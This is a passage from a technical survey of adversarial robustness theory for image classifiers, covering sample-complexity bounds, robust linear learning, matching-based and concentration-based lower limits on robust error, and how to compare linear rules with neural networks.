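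The difference is small in problems of ordinary size. Suppose σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.25. With 10,000 features, one example gives a standard risk below 0.01% and a robust risk of just over 50%, but three examples bring the robust risk below 1%. With 100 million features, one example is still enough without an attacker, but getting the robust risk below 1% takes about 120 examples.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of examples that any learning method needs, including methods that produce nonlinear rules. If μ is drawn at random from a standard Gaussian distribution, σ is of order d^(1/4) and n is at most a constant times ε²√d/ln d, the expected robust risk is almost 1/2. A more flexible model therefore cannot make up for having too few examples here, although rounding the inputs does so in the binary version of the problem. Bhagoji and colleagues removed the remaining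 logarithmic gap by calculating the exact minimum risk for every n.

### Separated classes and the effect of more data

Many real classes hardly overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies classes that some linear rule separates without any robust errors. Even for these classes, any learning method has an expected robust risk of at least order d/n on some data. On the same data, the linear rule with the largest margin has a standard risk of order 1/n, regardless of d. In these hard cases, the learner must place the boundary exactly to avoid robust errors, and it needs examples close to the margin to do so.

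The risk bound no longer depends on d if a linear rule would still make no errors against an attacker with radius ε + γ. A suitable method then reaches an expected robust risk of order Δ²/(γ²n) at radius ε, where Δ is the diameter of the data.

More data can also make a robust rule less accurate than an ordinary one on unaltered inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares two linear rules by their average margin, with weights limited to a fixed range. Ordinary training gives every feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of its estimated mean. Robust training does the same but drops features whose estimated mean is smaller than ε.

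If ε is smaller than every true mean, the difference in average margin first grows with n and then shrinks to zero. If ε is larger than every true mean, the difference grows with every added example, because robust training drops the features more reliably. Dropping them is right, since none of them helps under attack. So a widening gap in standard accuracy does not show that robust training has gone wrong.

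### Learning a linear rule without a Gaussian model

*Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) shows how to learn the best robust linear rule when the shape of the classes is unknown. If the weights are scaled so that the attacker can change the weighted sum by at most ε, the rule fails on an example exactly when its margin is at most ε.

Minimising the number of such failures directly is hard, because the count jumps as the weights change. Convex losses avoid the jumps, but no convex loss is guaranteed to give the best robust linear rule. The earlier result on convex losses and unique best rules does not help, because it assumes the training method can choose any function, not just a linear one.

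Dohmatob replaces each jump with a smooth step. One way is to count an example with margin m as Φ((ε − m)/b) of an error, where b is the width of the step. With ε = 0.5 and b = 0.1, an example with margin 0.5 counts as half an error and one with margin 0.6 as 0.16 of an error. The width must shrink as the number of examples grows. In an experiment with two features of very different variance, a fixed width never led to the best rule.

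If each class has a density and b shrinks at a suitable rate, the learned rule's robust risk exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most order √(d · ln n/n), for all attack strengths. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for Gaussian classes. With 1,000 features and a constant of 1, it takes about 190 million examples to bring the bound down to one percentage point. In Dohmatob's experiments with 20 features, the learned rule approached the best possible risk with at most 10,000 examples, both on Gaussian data and on Gaussian data with negative values set to zero.

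The guarantee applies to the weights that minimise the smoothed error count. The algorithm might stop at other weights, although it did not in the experiments. The method also gives no information about nonlinear rules, so one has to compare the result with them separately.

### Comparing three numbers

The first step in checking whether a linear rule is good enough for a real dataset is to set aside test inputs and choose a fixed attacker.

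1. Compute a lower limit on the number of robust errors that any rule must make on the test inputs.
2. Train a linear rule for robustness and count its robust errors. The margins give the exact number, so no simulated attack is needed.
3. Train a nonlinear rule, such as a neural network, against attacks. Then attack it with several strong methods, including some designed for this particular network. The failures they find are only a lower limit on its robust errors.
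4. Compare the three numbers, then count how often the two rules disagree, on unaltered inputs and under attack.

| Result | What it suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The linear rule is close to the lower limit | No rule can do much better | Test set too small or unrepresentative |
| The linear rule is far above the lower limit | A nonlinear rule might do better | Lower limit far too low |
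| The network makes fewer errors than the linear rule | Nonlinearity helps | Attack on the network too weak |
| The network makes as many errors or more | This network gives no advantage | Network poorly trained or short of data |

A weak attack can overestimate the network's robustness but not underestimate it. If the linear rule still does as well as the network, a stronger attack on the network cannot reverse the result on these inputs. If the network looks better, one needs stronger attacks or a proof before relying on that result. Most proposed defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them, as Zhang and Evans (2021) note in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*.

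### A lower limit from pairs of inputs

Bhagoji and colleagues' matching argument gives the first number. Given k test inputs from each class, we list every pair from opposite classes that lie at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both inputs in a pair to the same point, so every rule misclassifies at least one of them. Standard matching software finds M, the largest number of these pairs that share no inputs. Every rule therefore makes at least M robust errors on the 2k inputs.

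For example, suppose there are two classes of 1,000 inputs each, and 60 pairs. Every rule then makes at least 60 robust errors, or 3% of the 2,000 inputs. If the linear rule makes 80, a network can make at most 20 fewer, an improvement of one percentage point.

The limit is exact for the chosen inputs but usually too low for the distribution they came from, because it allows any rule, even one that memorises those inputs. Its average over possible samples is therefore at most the smallest robust risk on new inputs. A single sample can still give too high a value by chance, but with 2,000 inputs per class, subtracting 1.9 percentage points gives a lower bound on that risk with 95% confidence.

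In high dimensions, the lower limit can be too low to be useful. If the running example has 100 features, a Euclidean attacker and ε = 0.5, no rule has a robust risk below 6.7%. But with 2,000 inputs per class, even the closest pair from opposite classes is about 10 apart, far more than 2ε = 1, so the matching contains no pairs and the lower limit is zero. A limit of zero is therefore not evidence that a robust rule exists.

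Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used 2,000 training images per class from classes 3 and 7, and assumed a Euclidean attacker. They compared the limit with the errors of a network trained against attacks.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the two classes without an attack | Radius above which robust training failed to converge |
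|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 1.5 |

Below these radii, the networks still made more errors than the lower limit. The gap grew with the attacker's strength and was largest on CIFAR-10. The simulated attack may have missed some errors, which would make the true gaps larger. Because Bhagoji and colleagues tested the networks on the same images they used to compute the limit, poor performance on new images cannot explain the gaps. But the rule that reaches the limit may have to memorise those images, so a gap does not prove that a learnable rule could do better.

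The limit rose to 50% at a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Image size may explain part of the difference, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an MNIST image has 784. As the Gaussian example shows, individual inputs can be far apart in high dimensions even when their classes overlap.

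In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) report that the method gave limits close to zero on these images for attackers who can change every pixel a little.

### How far errors must spread

Prescott and colleagues estimate a different limit. A rule's standard risk is the share of unaltered inputs it gets wrong. An attacker can also cause an error on every input close enough to this error region, which enlarges the region. The concentration of the data is the smallest probability that a region can have after this enlargement, if its probability was at least a given value before. If this smallest probability is large, no rule whose standard risk is at least that given value can be robust.

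They search for such a region among half-spaces. They take candidate directions from the principal components of the images, raising the components' entries to various powers. For each direction, they place the boundary so that the half-space contains the required share of images, then keep the half-space that gains the fewest images when enlarged. On 784 independent standard normal features, with an attacker who can change each by 1, they found a half-space whose share of the data grew from 50% to 84.2% when enlarged, compared with a theoretical minimum of 84.1%.

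The next table compares their results with those of an earlier method that builds regions from boxes, when attackers may change every pixel value by up to ε.

| Dataset | ε | Required size of the region | After enlargement, half-space | After enlargement, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 6.3% | 18.1% |
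| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.01 | 5% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

These half-spaces barely grow, and a better search could only find regions that grow even less. Concentration alone therefore cannot explain why networks are so vulnerable on these datasets.

The half-space here is the region where a rule makes errors, not the region where it predicts one class. Outside it, the rule must give the true label, which may require a very complicated boundary, so these figures do not support linear classifiers. The calculation does not use the labels, so reassigning every image to a random class would not change the result.

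Zhang and Evans show the problem with two Gaussian classes. The error region that grows least lies on the far side of one class, where the correct label is obvious. In the running example, suppose the true label is +1 exactly when x is above 0. Points below −3.69 make up 2.3% of inputs, and enlarging this region by 0.5 raises its share to 5.9%. The same enlargement raises the share of a band around 0 from 2.3% to 9.4%. A trained rule is much more likely to make its errors in the band than below −3.69.

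To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans consider only error regions in which the labels are uncertain enough. They use a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that several people labelled. An image's uncertainty score is 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. The score averages below 0.1 over all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the most robust networks get wrong.

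For ε = 8/255 and a standard risk of at least 8%, the estimate based on half-spaces is that a robust accuracy of about 90% is possible. Requiring an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 lowers the estimate to 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%. The true limit could be higher than 82%, because the search may have missed regions that grow less. The estimate also doesn't show how much of this accuracy a linear rule could achieve and how much needs a nonlinear one.

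### Why a network may fall short

If a network does no better than the linear rule, its robust errors on the training inputs help explain why. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network against attacks on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. It classified 87% of test images correctly without an attack, but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

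A large difference like the one on CIFAR-10 suggests too little data rather than too simple a model. The network can represent a rule that withstands attacks on the training images, but this robustness does not carry over to new images. A linear rule may then do better because it needs fewer examples, and the result could change with a larger training set. If the network also fails on many training images, more data is less likely to help, and the next things to try are a larger network, a different training method or a weaker attacker.

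Mislabelled and ambiguous images also matter, though less than one might expect. Zhang and Evans excluded the 2% of CIFAR-10 test images with the most uncertain labels when evaluating one robust network. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if the network had been wrong on every excluded image.

### Where the two rules disagree

Comparing the rules input by input shows whether they fail on the same inputs, which the two risks alone do not show. Suppose that under attack, only the linear rule fails on 300 of 10,000 test inputs, and only the network fails on another 100. The network's robust risk is then 2 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points at 95% confidence. The 300 inputs show where a nonlinear boundary helps, and may, for instance, belong to one subtype of a class.

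The rate at which two rules disagree on unaltered inputs limits only the difference in their standard risk. As with the clustered data, the rules can agree on almost all of these inputs and still differ greatly under attack.

### Linear rules on learned features

A linear rule on raw pixels is often a poor candidate. A common alternative is a linear probe, which is a linear rule fitted to the internal activations of a trained network. The probe is linear in the activations but usually nonlinear in the original input. Its success shows that the network has transformed the input into features on which a linear rule works, but does not show that a linear rule on the raw input would be enough.

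If the attacker changes the activations directly, the probe is an ordinary linear rule, and its robust errors can be counted exactly. Dohmatob's method also applies, because it makes no assumption about how the features arose. If the attacker changes the original input instead, the network may amplify a small change. For example, if the network can stretch Euclidean distances by a factor of up to 20, an activation vector at distance 1 from the probe's boundary is guaranteed to keep its label only for input changes of length below 0.05.

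This guarantee can be very cautious, since the network may stretch distances much less than the worst case in the directions that matter. A simulated attack on the whole system, from input to probe, gives an upper limit on robustness. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear rule on the same activations, trained on the same examples and tested against the same attacker, shows whether the linear probe is enough. Comparing it with a linear rule on the raw input mainly measures how much the network's features help.
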